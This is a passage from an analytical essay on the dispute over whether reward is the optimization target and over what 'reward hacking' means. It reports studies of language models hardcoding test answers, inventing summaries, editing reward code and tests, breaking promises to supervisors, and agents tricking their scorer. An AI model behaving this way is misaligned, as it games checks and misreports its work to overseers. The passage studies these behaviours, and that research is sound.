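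Abel and Ho go further and treat reward as a language whose expressions refer to preferences among policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions can have the same meaning, as an active sentence and its passive counterpart do. This account fits reward as a definition of the task, and they discuss separately how some forms of reward make planning and learning easier. "Utility" doesn't translate "reward" in that second role. A decision theorist who reads that a designer "added reward to speed up learning" can instead call the added reward a "training signal" and keep the rest of his vocabulary. He would also need extra terms for newer senses of "utility". *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, uses "general utility" for objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state, such as visiting them all equally often. Since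 a few extra words remove the conflict, "reward" and "utility" are a case of polysemy rather than taxonomic incommensurability.

If both words were banned, researchers would still disagree about method. Some think that any goal worth giving a machine should satisfy the axioms, while others want strict safety rules, limits on averages or deliberately random behaviour, and would change the axioms to get them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for allowing as wide a class of utility functions as possible, and does without rewards in general. Decision theorists had similar arguments among themselves long before reinforcement learning researchers adopted their axioms. Robert Aumann, for example, published a theory of utility without the completeness axiom in 1962.

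## The dispute over whether reward is the optimization target

A few extra words can distinguish "reward" from "utility", but people who all use "reward" in the machine-learning sense have found it much harder to agree on whether trained systems will seek it. Their dispute took its present form in July 2022, when Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and criticize work. Some readers found the title's claim obvious, others thought it was false of every system worth worrying about, and a few thought it was a remark about terminology. Such different reactions among specialists may mean that they failed to translate the claim.

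### The view Turner attacked

Most reinforcement learning researchers speak of maximizing reward, as Sutton and Barto's textbook does. Michael Littman, for example, wrote in 1996 that in the problems he considered, the purpose of his agents' actions "is to maximize reward". Turner quotes this line in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) and guesses that the habit came from control theorists of the 1950s, who spoke of minimizing cost.

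Alignment writers concluded from this that an agent that really maximizes its reward signal could be expected, once clever enough, to stop doing its task and take control of whatever produces the signal. They call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains electrically. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically means creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He thought the approach looked unpromising because such systems would tend to wirehead as they became more intelligent.

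Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued similarly when someone suggested in an online discussion that an AI trained on people's feedback would ask permission before doing anything they might dislike. He answered that it would ask only because it had learned to avoid making people type "Bad AI!", and that "when it is more powerful it can directly prevent humans from typing this". He was thinking of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power.

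Michael Cohen and colleagues made a more careful argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Suppose people send an agent a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrived every time people were satisfied. The agent then has a reason to take control of sending the reward.

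### Three claims under one title

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up, pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. A reward optimizer would choose to have the button pressed while the trash stays on the floor rather than put the trash in the can without a button press. The definition concerns only the robot's choices, so a robot can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

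Turner distinguished two senses in which reward is not the optimization target, but his post also relies on a third, weaker claim that is easier to defend.

- Reinforcement learning does not produce reward optimizers by definition.
- Reward functions do not represent goals. They are schedules that determine which behaviour training strengthens, and by how much.
- Trained systems will not mainly value their reward signal.

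Turner supports the claim about definition with an analogy. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving many descendants, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to leave as many as possible. Selecting systems for something therefore doesn't guarantee that they pursue it. This seems right, and few of Turner's critics deny it, though several said it wasn't new. Eric Drexler had written in 2019 that rewards guide training and are not sources of value to the agents that training produces. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which they wrote with others, already contained the point. Turner replied that he had believed the opposite throughout his doctorate, and that researchers who called the point obvious often ignored it in their later reasoning.

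The claim that reward functions don't represent goals is more doubtful. Hubinger answered that designers often do write them as objectives, and that anyone with something like AIXI could use a reward function to build a reward maximizer directly. Turner thinks these designers misunderstand what their reward function does to a network, though he makes an exception for reward shaping. But a reward function can both express a goal and change a network's behavior. Similarly, a teacher's marking scheme describes what the teacher considers a good essay and also changes how pupils write, whether or not any pupil comes to care about marks. Turner has shown that a network need not adopt the goal that the designer wrote down, but the reward function may still represent that goal.

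Only the claim about what trained systems will value is a prediction. It could be false even if the other two claims were true.

### What a reward does to a policy

Turner's case starts from what the training program does with the number. The simplest example is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and give it one adjustable number for each, called a logit. The policy turns the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ into probabilities:

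$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}.$$

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The program draws an action $a$ at random with these probabilities, receives a reward $r$, and changes the policy's weights $\theta$, which here are just the two logits, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a).$$

The designer chooses the learning rate $\alpha$, a small number. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. In tasks with many steps, the return from the current step onwards replaces $r$.

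Suppose the program draws A, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. The gradient is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for $z_A$ and $-0.5$ for $z_B$.
2. Multiplying by the learning rate and the reward gives changes of 0.05 and −0.05, and these are the new logits.
3. The probability of A is now $1/(1 + e^{-0.1})$, or about 52.5%.

A reward of 2 would have moved the logits twice as far and raised the probability to about 55%. Keeping the reward at 1 and doubling the learning rate would have had the same effect. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to about 47.5%. This is what Turner means in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* when he says that reward basically controls the learning rate for each action in each situation. He adds that PPO, a later refinement of REINFORCE, uses the "advantage", which measures how much better an action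 turned out than expected. With either algorithm, the reward affects the policy only by changing its weights. The policy in the example never receives the reward as an input, and with only two logits it is probably too simple to want anything.

However, the same arithmetic also supports the textbook description. Suppose that A always pays 1 and B always pays 0, so that the expected reward is just $\pi(A)$. From the starting point, the program draws A half the time, so the average change in $z_A$ is half of 0.05, or 0.025. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $z_A$ is

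$$\pi(A)\,\pi(B) = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25,$$

and multiplying it by the learning rate also gives 0.025. On average, then, REINFORCE moves the policy up the slope of expected reward, and if training continues, $\pi(A)$ approaches 1. "Reward scales a change of weights" and "reinforcement learning maximizes reward" are both reasonable descriptions of this program. They conflict only if somebody takes the second one to describe what the finished policy is after.

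The example doesn't show what a large network will value. Turner's post originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general of policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network. We can't work out from the update rule alone which grooves a large network will end up with.

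### Would training find a reward-seeker?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that while the robot is tidying up, its network is probably representing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen habits that involve trash and cans. The robot may later learn that the button causes updates, but by then it has no habit of acting to get them. Selection for high reward also doesn't favour reward optimizers in particular. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

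Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner explores thoroughly. Turner remarks that such an algorithm could force you to cross the world for cocaine, if cocaine were rewarding enough. A real robot would soon destroy itself if it tried every action, so it can't explore that thoroughly and may never press a button that gives it reward. It might also avoid the button on purpose. A robot that cares about tidying and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the button would make it care more about buttons and less about trash. Turner thinks this is usually why people don't wirehead.

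Paul Christiano disagreed. In his view, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. He said incomplete exploration would preserve the second policy only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that they hardly ever do. When people rate a model's answers, for example, the model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like best. Steve Byrnes took a position in between. He pointed out that other features of training, such as a penalty on large weights, can outweigh a slightly higher reward, and he would have softened Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

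Wei Dai suggested how a reward optimizer might arise if the network also receives its latest reward as an input. A curious network could evaluate whether increasing this number would be good. Even if it rated the idea as bad, a small change of weights that made it rate the idea as good would raise the expected reward, so training should favour that change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had inspired the post, objected that training can't push a network towards behaviour it never tries. Matthew Gray thought it could, provided that something in the weights already controls how much the network pursues reward. Turner answered that training may first produce simpler habits that already earn the reward. For example, a robot that already grabs every lollipop it sees gets no extra reward from learning to grab lollipops for the sake of reward.

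Both sides were arguing about what gradient descent would do in networks they had not examined, and Turner called his own model "weakly held". He expected intelligent systems to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward. He also admitted in a footnote that most people would probably choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. That admission is awkward because he had used the same choice to explain what a reward optimizer is, although he cautioned that he did not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. Experiments on language models have since given both sides better evidence, and Turner made some admissions in a later post.

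### Systems that search ahead

In September 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* restricting its argument to "the model-free policy gradient setting", including REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods adjust a policy directly from the results of past actions, whereas a model-based system predicts the results of its actions before it chooses.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning under a pseudonym, thinks this restriction leaves out nearly everything that matters. His main example, in the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, is DeepMind's AlphaZero. It chooses moves by searching possible continuations of the game and using a network to estimate how promising each position is. If the search goes on long enough, it reaches the ends of games, and actual wins and losses replace the estimates. Gwern regards the network as just a cache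 that saves the search from repeating work. He also points out that search programs that are ahead give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

Turner replied that the search in AlphaZero relies on learned estimates, so the whole system may pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. If most of its power came from searching on the reward itself, he would accept that reward was its target. By this point they were disagreeing mainly about how much the search contributes to AlphaZero's power, which can be measured.

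Gwern also argued that Turner's claim fails even with the restriction, because a model-free method can produce a policy that is not model-free. He borrowed an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. The left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and if someone swaps the rewards after training, it keeps pulling left. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and the experimenter swaps the rewards from time to time during training. Even when its weights are then fixed, this network responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changing to the other one, so REINFORCE has produced a policy that keeps track of where the reward is.

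This is a good argument against the view that the name of a training algorithm settles how its policies behave. But neither example quite tests Turner's prediction. AlphaZero's reward is winning, and the other system's only task is to collect reward, so neither ever has to choose between doing its task and getting reward. Gwern also makes the wider claim that humans and language models optimize reward. Companies that use reinforcement learning on language models mostly choose relatives of REINFORCE, so Turner's note formally covers that stage of training. The second lever example explains why Gwern doesn't find this reassuring.

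Other readers of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* defended Bostrom, whose statement Turner had called "nonsense". One pointed out that *Superintelligence* describes algorithms that gradually build up an evaluation of states and actions, which REINFORCE does not do. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, took Bostrom to mean a system that keeps learning and aims at long-term consequences. She accepted that training often misses the policy with the highest reward, but did not find this comforting. If a system would be dangerous when training works perfectly, she argued, hoping that flaws in training will make it safe is like hoping that a rocket will reach the Moon because of errors its navigators did not account for. Byrnes agreed that nobody should assume two errors will cancel, but thought wireheading might be a case where they do, because a system that foresees what the button would do to it has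 a reason to stay away.

Some people think that a sufficiently clever planner will seek reward whatever its training. One neuroscientist in the discussion held that people choose by predicting how rewarding each outcome will be, but do it badly, and that a smarter planner would do it better. Others answered that many intelligent people care about things other than their own pleasure, without seeming to be mistaken. In his *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes has the pessimist describe a machine that gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You come to want the cookies rather than the clouds, and you would hack the machine if you could do so safely. The optimist replies that language models trained on human feedback don't seem to behave like this. The story also assumes the point in dispute, because people want cookies before they see the machine, whereas Turner asks whether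 a network will want the reward number at all.

### Whose target?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disliked Turner's title because it implies there is only one optimization target. He distinguished the target of the reinforcement learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, and avoided speaking of the "agent's" target because "agent" could mean either. Ngo predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would give mostly sensible answers if someone asked them about the targets in these terms. He compared Turner to someone who learns that people don't aim at genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are wrong to say evolution optimizes for it.

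This distinction led Turner to provisionally withdraw at least one criticism. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he had said that *Reward is Enough*, a paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and others, contained an obvious error. The paper's hypothesis is that maximizing reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce general intelligence. Ngo pointed out that this could be true whether or not the resulting policy wants reward. Turner reread the paper and decided that he had misunderstood part of it, though he still thought that Sutton and his colleagues were missing the key points.

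A later post argues that capabilities researchers, who try to build the most powerful systems they can, themselves aim for high reward, as long as their methods are also efficient and work across many tasks. Turner's claim then becomes only that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. The post describes this narrower claim as more obvious and less interesting than Turner's version. But the researchers' aims might still affect what their policies do. The post predicts that a policy trained with Dreamer, a powerful model-based method, would look more like a reward maximizer than one trained with an algorithm that was only good enough for a small experiment.

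Van Merwijk asked Turner about two sentences. Both say that a reward function affects a model only by reinforcing computations already there, and that it doesn't encode the model's own goal. One calls the reward function an objective, and the other says it is not one. Van Merwijk found no difference in what the two sentences imply about the model. Turner compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. Neither researcher named an observation they would disagree about.

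Turner had another such argument with Daniel Filan about an article on animal learning, which says that animals may learn to optimize the expected sum of future rewards. Filan took "rewards" to mean how much an animal values things like cheese, and thought the claim was plausible. Turner took the word to mean a signal in the brain, and thought the claim was probably false. Once they had explained their readings, they were arguing about what the article meant.

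Turner had a different kind of disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. By Turner's account, Bengio showed a slide at an alignment workshop saying that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A commenter suggested that they had misunderstood each other because Bengio was describing the training process and Turner the trained policy. Turner rejected this, saying that Bengio had been predicting how policies would behave in situations unlike their training, and that the next slide cited Cohen and colleagues. If Turner's account is right, they understood each other and disagreed about what reinforcement learning produces.

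### "Cognition-updater"

Turner proposed banning the word "reward" and using "cognition-updater" instead. The question about the robot then becomes why it would seize a button that updates its cognition, which sounds like a strange thing to want. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he called "reward" possibly the worst name for the signal, because people know that rewarding things are desirable and can't think neutrally about whether an AI will desire them. He has a point, since researchers also say that a language model learning to predict text "minimizes its loss", and few people worry that it will break into the computer to set the loss to zero.

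But "cognition-updater" isn't neutral either. It describes the number by what it does to a network's weights, and so builds in Turner's view that reward functions do not represent goals. It also fails as a translation of "reward" in AIXI, which has no weights to update and chooses actions by the reward it expects. A fairer ban would remove "cognition-updater" as well, along with "agent", "maximize", "objective" and "optimization target". The two sides could then no longer argue about whether reward is an objective, or whether the textbooks are wrong to say that agents maximize it, but they would still disagree about several things.

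- For years, a person has entered a number into a robot's training program whenever the robot tidied up. The robot can now tidy up without the number, or get the number without tidying up. Which will it do, and does this depend on how the program used the number?
- Does a network that predicts the number, and acts on its prediction, score enough extra during training for gradient descent to find it?
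- Will a capable network ever try the unusual actions that would give it control of the number, or will it foresee the effect on itself and avoid them?
- Do conclusions about programs like REINFORCE apply to systems that search ahead, or that react to the numbers they received earlier?
- Should designers look for a scoring rule that would be safe even if a system pushed the score as high as possible? Turner thinks they should stop looking, and consider which habits each number will strengthen.

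The last question is about method and the others are about facts. Someone could settle the question about the robot by building one and watching what it does, although the answer might not hold for a cleverer robot.

### An ambiguous sentence

The dispute is not a case of taxonomic incommensurability, because the two sides do not hold incompatible laws about reward, as Kuhn's principle requires. The best candidates for such laws are "reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it" and "a clever enough agent seeks reward", but these are compatible because seeking reward may be one of the behaviours that reward strengthens. Turner says this himself, and describes how it could happen to a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. Both sides also expect the same logits, 0.05 and −0.05, in the two-action example.

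The two sides make rival predictions about the same trained systems. A subscript on "target" removes the ambiguity, and both sides can use it without redefining "policy", "update" or "gradient". They also need a subscript on "agent", but they would need that even if "target" were unambiguous.

The best evidence for a deeper failure of communication is how long the misunderstanding lasted. Turner complained in *Reward is not the optimization target* that he had to explain the point every week, even to researchers who had told him they already knew it. Van Merwijk's explanation was that one person describes an idea, and a second doesn't understand the description, works the idea out alone, writes a new description, and then believes the first one never contained the idea. A third person later does the same to the second. Kuhn might have seen these as people who have learned two lexicons and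 keep forgetting which one they are using. But each person in Van Merwijk's account eventually understands the idea and can state it in familiar words, as one would expect if the idea were difficult but translatable.

The disagreement also isn't between specialties in Kuhn's sense. Turner, Christiano and Bengio all learned "reward" from the same equations, and Turner changed his mind without changing fields. The sentence they dispute is ambiguous, but their underlying disagreement is about empirical questions and method.

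## "Reward hacking": one phrase for two behaviours

By 2025, testers had caught many language models cheating on programming tasks, for example by hardcoding the answers to tests. People called this "reward hacking", and some concluded that Turner was wrong to predict that trained systems wouldn't mainly value their reward. Whether the cheating counts against his prediction depends on what the phrase means, and researchers have used it broadly from the start.

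### Closed eyes and altered sensors

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used "reward hacking" for cases where an easy trick maximizes the objective a designer wrote down but defeats the designer's purpose. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make new ones. If the designer notices that a robot doing a good job uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

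The definition also covers wireheading. Even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game has to come from a physical device, so a program playing the game could tamper with the sensor that counts its points.

Their definition doesn't include motives, so a robot that closes its eyes is hacking its reward whether it wants the reward, dislikes the sight of messes, or has a habit that training happened to strengthen.

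### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what training uses. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

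$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, a change of policy can raise the proxy return and lower the true one.

Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. Cleaning just the attic gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning just the other two rooms gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The robot can then raise its proxy return only by cleaning more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return never falls.

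This changes if the robot may act at random. Compare a policy that always cleans just the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy returns are 1 and 0.9, but the true returns are 1 and 1.9, so the pair is now hackable. More generally, Skalse and colleagues considered the set of all policies that respond only to the current state, including random ones. They proved that two reward functions are unhackable over this set only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same return. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that fits neither case, provided at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour.

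The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The definition is also symmetric, so a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues admit that a robot is very unlikely to find that policy and that their definition is arguably too strict.

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Other researchers had distinguished it from "reward gaming", but Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state recorded its effects. Their definition, like the one from 2016, leaves motives out. It describes a pair of reward functions and a set of policies, and researchers can apply it before training anything.

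### Turner's answer

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested how often language models released in 2025 exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring. In one of their eight settings, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary for the empty file. In another, a model working in customer service could choose not to send angry customers the link for rating its performance. Every model cheated at least sometimes in most settings.

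Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 300% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, a post that probably dates from late 2025, Turner rejected the inference that models hack rewards because reinforcement learning makes them want rewards. He argued that the 2016 definition covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by making its reward function always return the maximum value. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as hardcoding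 the answers to tests. Turner's 2022 prediction was about reward optimization, and he says the cheating seen so far is "basically pure specification gaming".

The phrase had confused Turner too. He had already drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong when he remembered that they weren't about specification gaming. He found some support for this memory in an old argument with another researcher, John Wentworth. Wentworth had complained that Turner's plan for training an AI to care about diamonds ignored specification gaming, and Turner hadn't cited *Reward is not the optimization target* in his reply, though he habitually cites it.

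Turner is right that cheating alone doesn't refute him. But his claim that the observed cheating has been pure specification gaming is too strong, because he defines specification gaming by what a system does and reward optimization by why it does it. A model that hardcodes answers because it wants a high reward is doing both. Turner accepts that reward optimization need not involve tampering, and that nobody yet knew how to test reliably why a model had acted as it did. He therefore had no good way to rule out that some of the cheats were attempts to get reward.

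Asking the model or reading its reasoning may not help. Turner gives four ways to interpret a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X".

- It is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It is imitating text from its training data in which AIs reason about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It values reward for its own sake.

Only the last of these is what he argued against in 2022.

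### Models that have already read about reward

Turner did retract one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, and that it wouldn't know about reward that early. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may already have thoughts about getting reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. In 2022 Turner was thinking mainly of robots, and he noted that he hadn't analysed the case of starting with a language model.

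He gives two further reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely. Models may have learned from their reading that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may do the same once they consider themselves clever AIs. It also seems easier than he expected to give a model whatever priorities one likes, so someone could probably produce a reward optimizer on purpose. Even so, he predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if there were a credible published result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three criteria.

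1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard training, so nobody has told the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward. Unintended ways of completing the task don't count.

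A second prediction is about the cause. It would fail if the first one failed and researchers also showed that reinforcement learning alone was responsible for the result, for example by replicating it in a model that had read nothing about AI, or by showing that it persisted after they removed stereotypes about misbehaving AIs.

The third criterion needs interpretation. A model that submits a summary of a nonexistent article has, in an ordinary sense, deceived the program that scores it, but Turner would presumably call this specification gaming.

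### An early test of tampering

Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks with flawed scoring. The first task rewarded it for flattering users' political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then tested it on a task that wasn't in its training, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. By their count, it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 is close to the smaller count. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

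Turner stresses that the model almost never tampered with the reward function, as he would have expected, even though the function was plainly broken. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the same experiment among several showing that rewarding some hacks can lead to worse behaviour. Both descriptions are fair, since training on small tricks raised the rate of tampering from zero to about 1 in 730. We can't infer much about the model's motives from either. A model that wanted reward might leave the code alone because it didn't notice the opportunity, and one that didn't want reward might edit the code because it had got used to editing files.

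### What are the cheating models after?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that more time to think should make models cheat less if they cheat on impulse, but might make them cheat more if they cheat deliberately. All the models they tested cheated somewhat more with high reasoning effort than with low, though the results varied between settings. The Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning at all, so some of the cheating is probably impulsive.

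In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) attempted the sort of test that Turner said was missing. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helping users, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one whose goal is to help them. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

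1. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, from an imaginary world. In that world the grader prefers one way of writing code, and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, prefers the opposite. A second set of documents reverses these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

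Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a model behaves in way $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. The difference

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

is positive if the model sides with the grader. The opposition matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of instructions because models often recognize instructions as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because that was what graders would reward. They checked the method on models that they had trained to please one known authority, and it picked out the right one.

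They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader on coding style, though more strongly in some tasks than in others. Results changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leaders.

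These results don't refute Turner's prediction. Breaking the promise is a way of finishing the task, so the model never has to give up the task to get reward, and the model doesn't interfere with the grader. But the results on style are hard to explain as specification gaming. Double quotation marks don't make a program work any better, so a model that adopts them because the grader likes them, against its users' wishes, is responding to the grader and not just looking for an easy way to do the task. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Checkpoints without safety training may also behave differently from released models.

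It is also unclear how closely cheating and reward-seeking are connected. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They also cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) as evidence that training on overt hacks makes models misbehave in other situations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by contrast, describes models that learned many ways to cheat but acquired only "some light drive" to use them, without becoming broadly misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation worked together for days on ways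 to trick their scorer into accepting cheats.

### Other ways to divide the cases

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the uses of the phrase differently. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" happens in training, when a model gets high reward for something its developers didn't want to reward. "Task gaming" happens when a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that trained a model, without changing what the program did. After some failures, o1-preview made the program copy an existing model and add random noise to imitate training.

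The two behaviours often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A model that learns to flatter because raters like flattery isn't gaming a task, and a model can learn to game tasks just by being trained on documents about reward hacking. The two are nearly the same in a model that seeks reward, because it treats earning reward as its task and may cheat at that.

The table shows how three of these classes apply to some simple cases. The entries are judgements based on the definitions.

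| Behaviour | Reward optimization (Turner) | Reward-seeking (Højmark and colleagues) | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters raters out of habit | No | No | No |
| Hardcodes answers just to get its code accepted | No | Only if it is guided by beliefs about a grader | Yes |
| Uses double quotation marks because the grader likes them | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Reliably leaves its task to press a reward button, without any idea of reward | Yes | No | No |
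| Leaves a task undone and overwrites its stored reward because it wants the number | Yes | Yes | Usually |

A reader of Turner's post raised a harder case. An AI that was supposed to make a function run quickly overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. The reader wasn't sure which of Turner's classes this belonged to, and suspected that the distinction wasn't natural. Another reader replied that the AI was gaming its specification, because the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. Nobody disagrees about which code the AI changed, but the classification depends on whether the timer counts as part of the reward function. If it does, the AI was tampering with its reward.

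### Does splitting the phrase settle the dispute?

Turner's reward optimizers and the reward-seekers of Højmark and colleagues overlap, but neither class contains the other, which is enough for the first of the four questions if one looks only at membership. But the classes don't contrast in the way Kuhn's principle requires. Someone who puts a model in both classes expects it to follow its grader's preferences and to choose reward over the task, and a model can do both. People who use these terms also make rival claims about the same models, so the answer to the second question is yes.

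New words easily remove the ambiguity. Turner recommends "specification gaming", and others say "cheating" or "task gaming". Nobody has to redefine "policy" or "grader" to use these terms. One of Turner's readers said that by AIs wanting to get reward, he means that they do things that would make an untampered reward function give a higher number. He wasn't convinced he needed to stop saying this, but would consider an alternative if it sounded natural and was about as short.

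The choice of terms does affect which evidence people consider relevant. No number of hardcoded tests could refute Turner's prediction, but a change in quotation marks counts as evidence of reward-seeking. This resembles Kuhn's warning that two communities may use the same experiment to support different statements. But here each side can say in ordinary words what it expects a model to do, and the other side can check.

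Even if everyone stopped saying "reward hacking", they would still disagree about whether a model that cheats on tests would also abandon a task to raise its score, and about how much that matters. One reader thought it mattered little, because a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Another replied that future models may keep learning while people use them, and that if they are likely to pursue the signal, developers should do more to protect it. So "reward hacking" is a case of polysemy, combined with a factual disagreement about what models pursue and a practical one about what to do.

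## "Goal": inferred from choices, set by the designer, or held in mind

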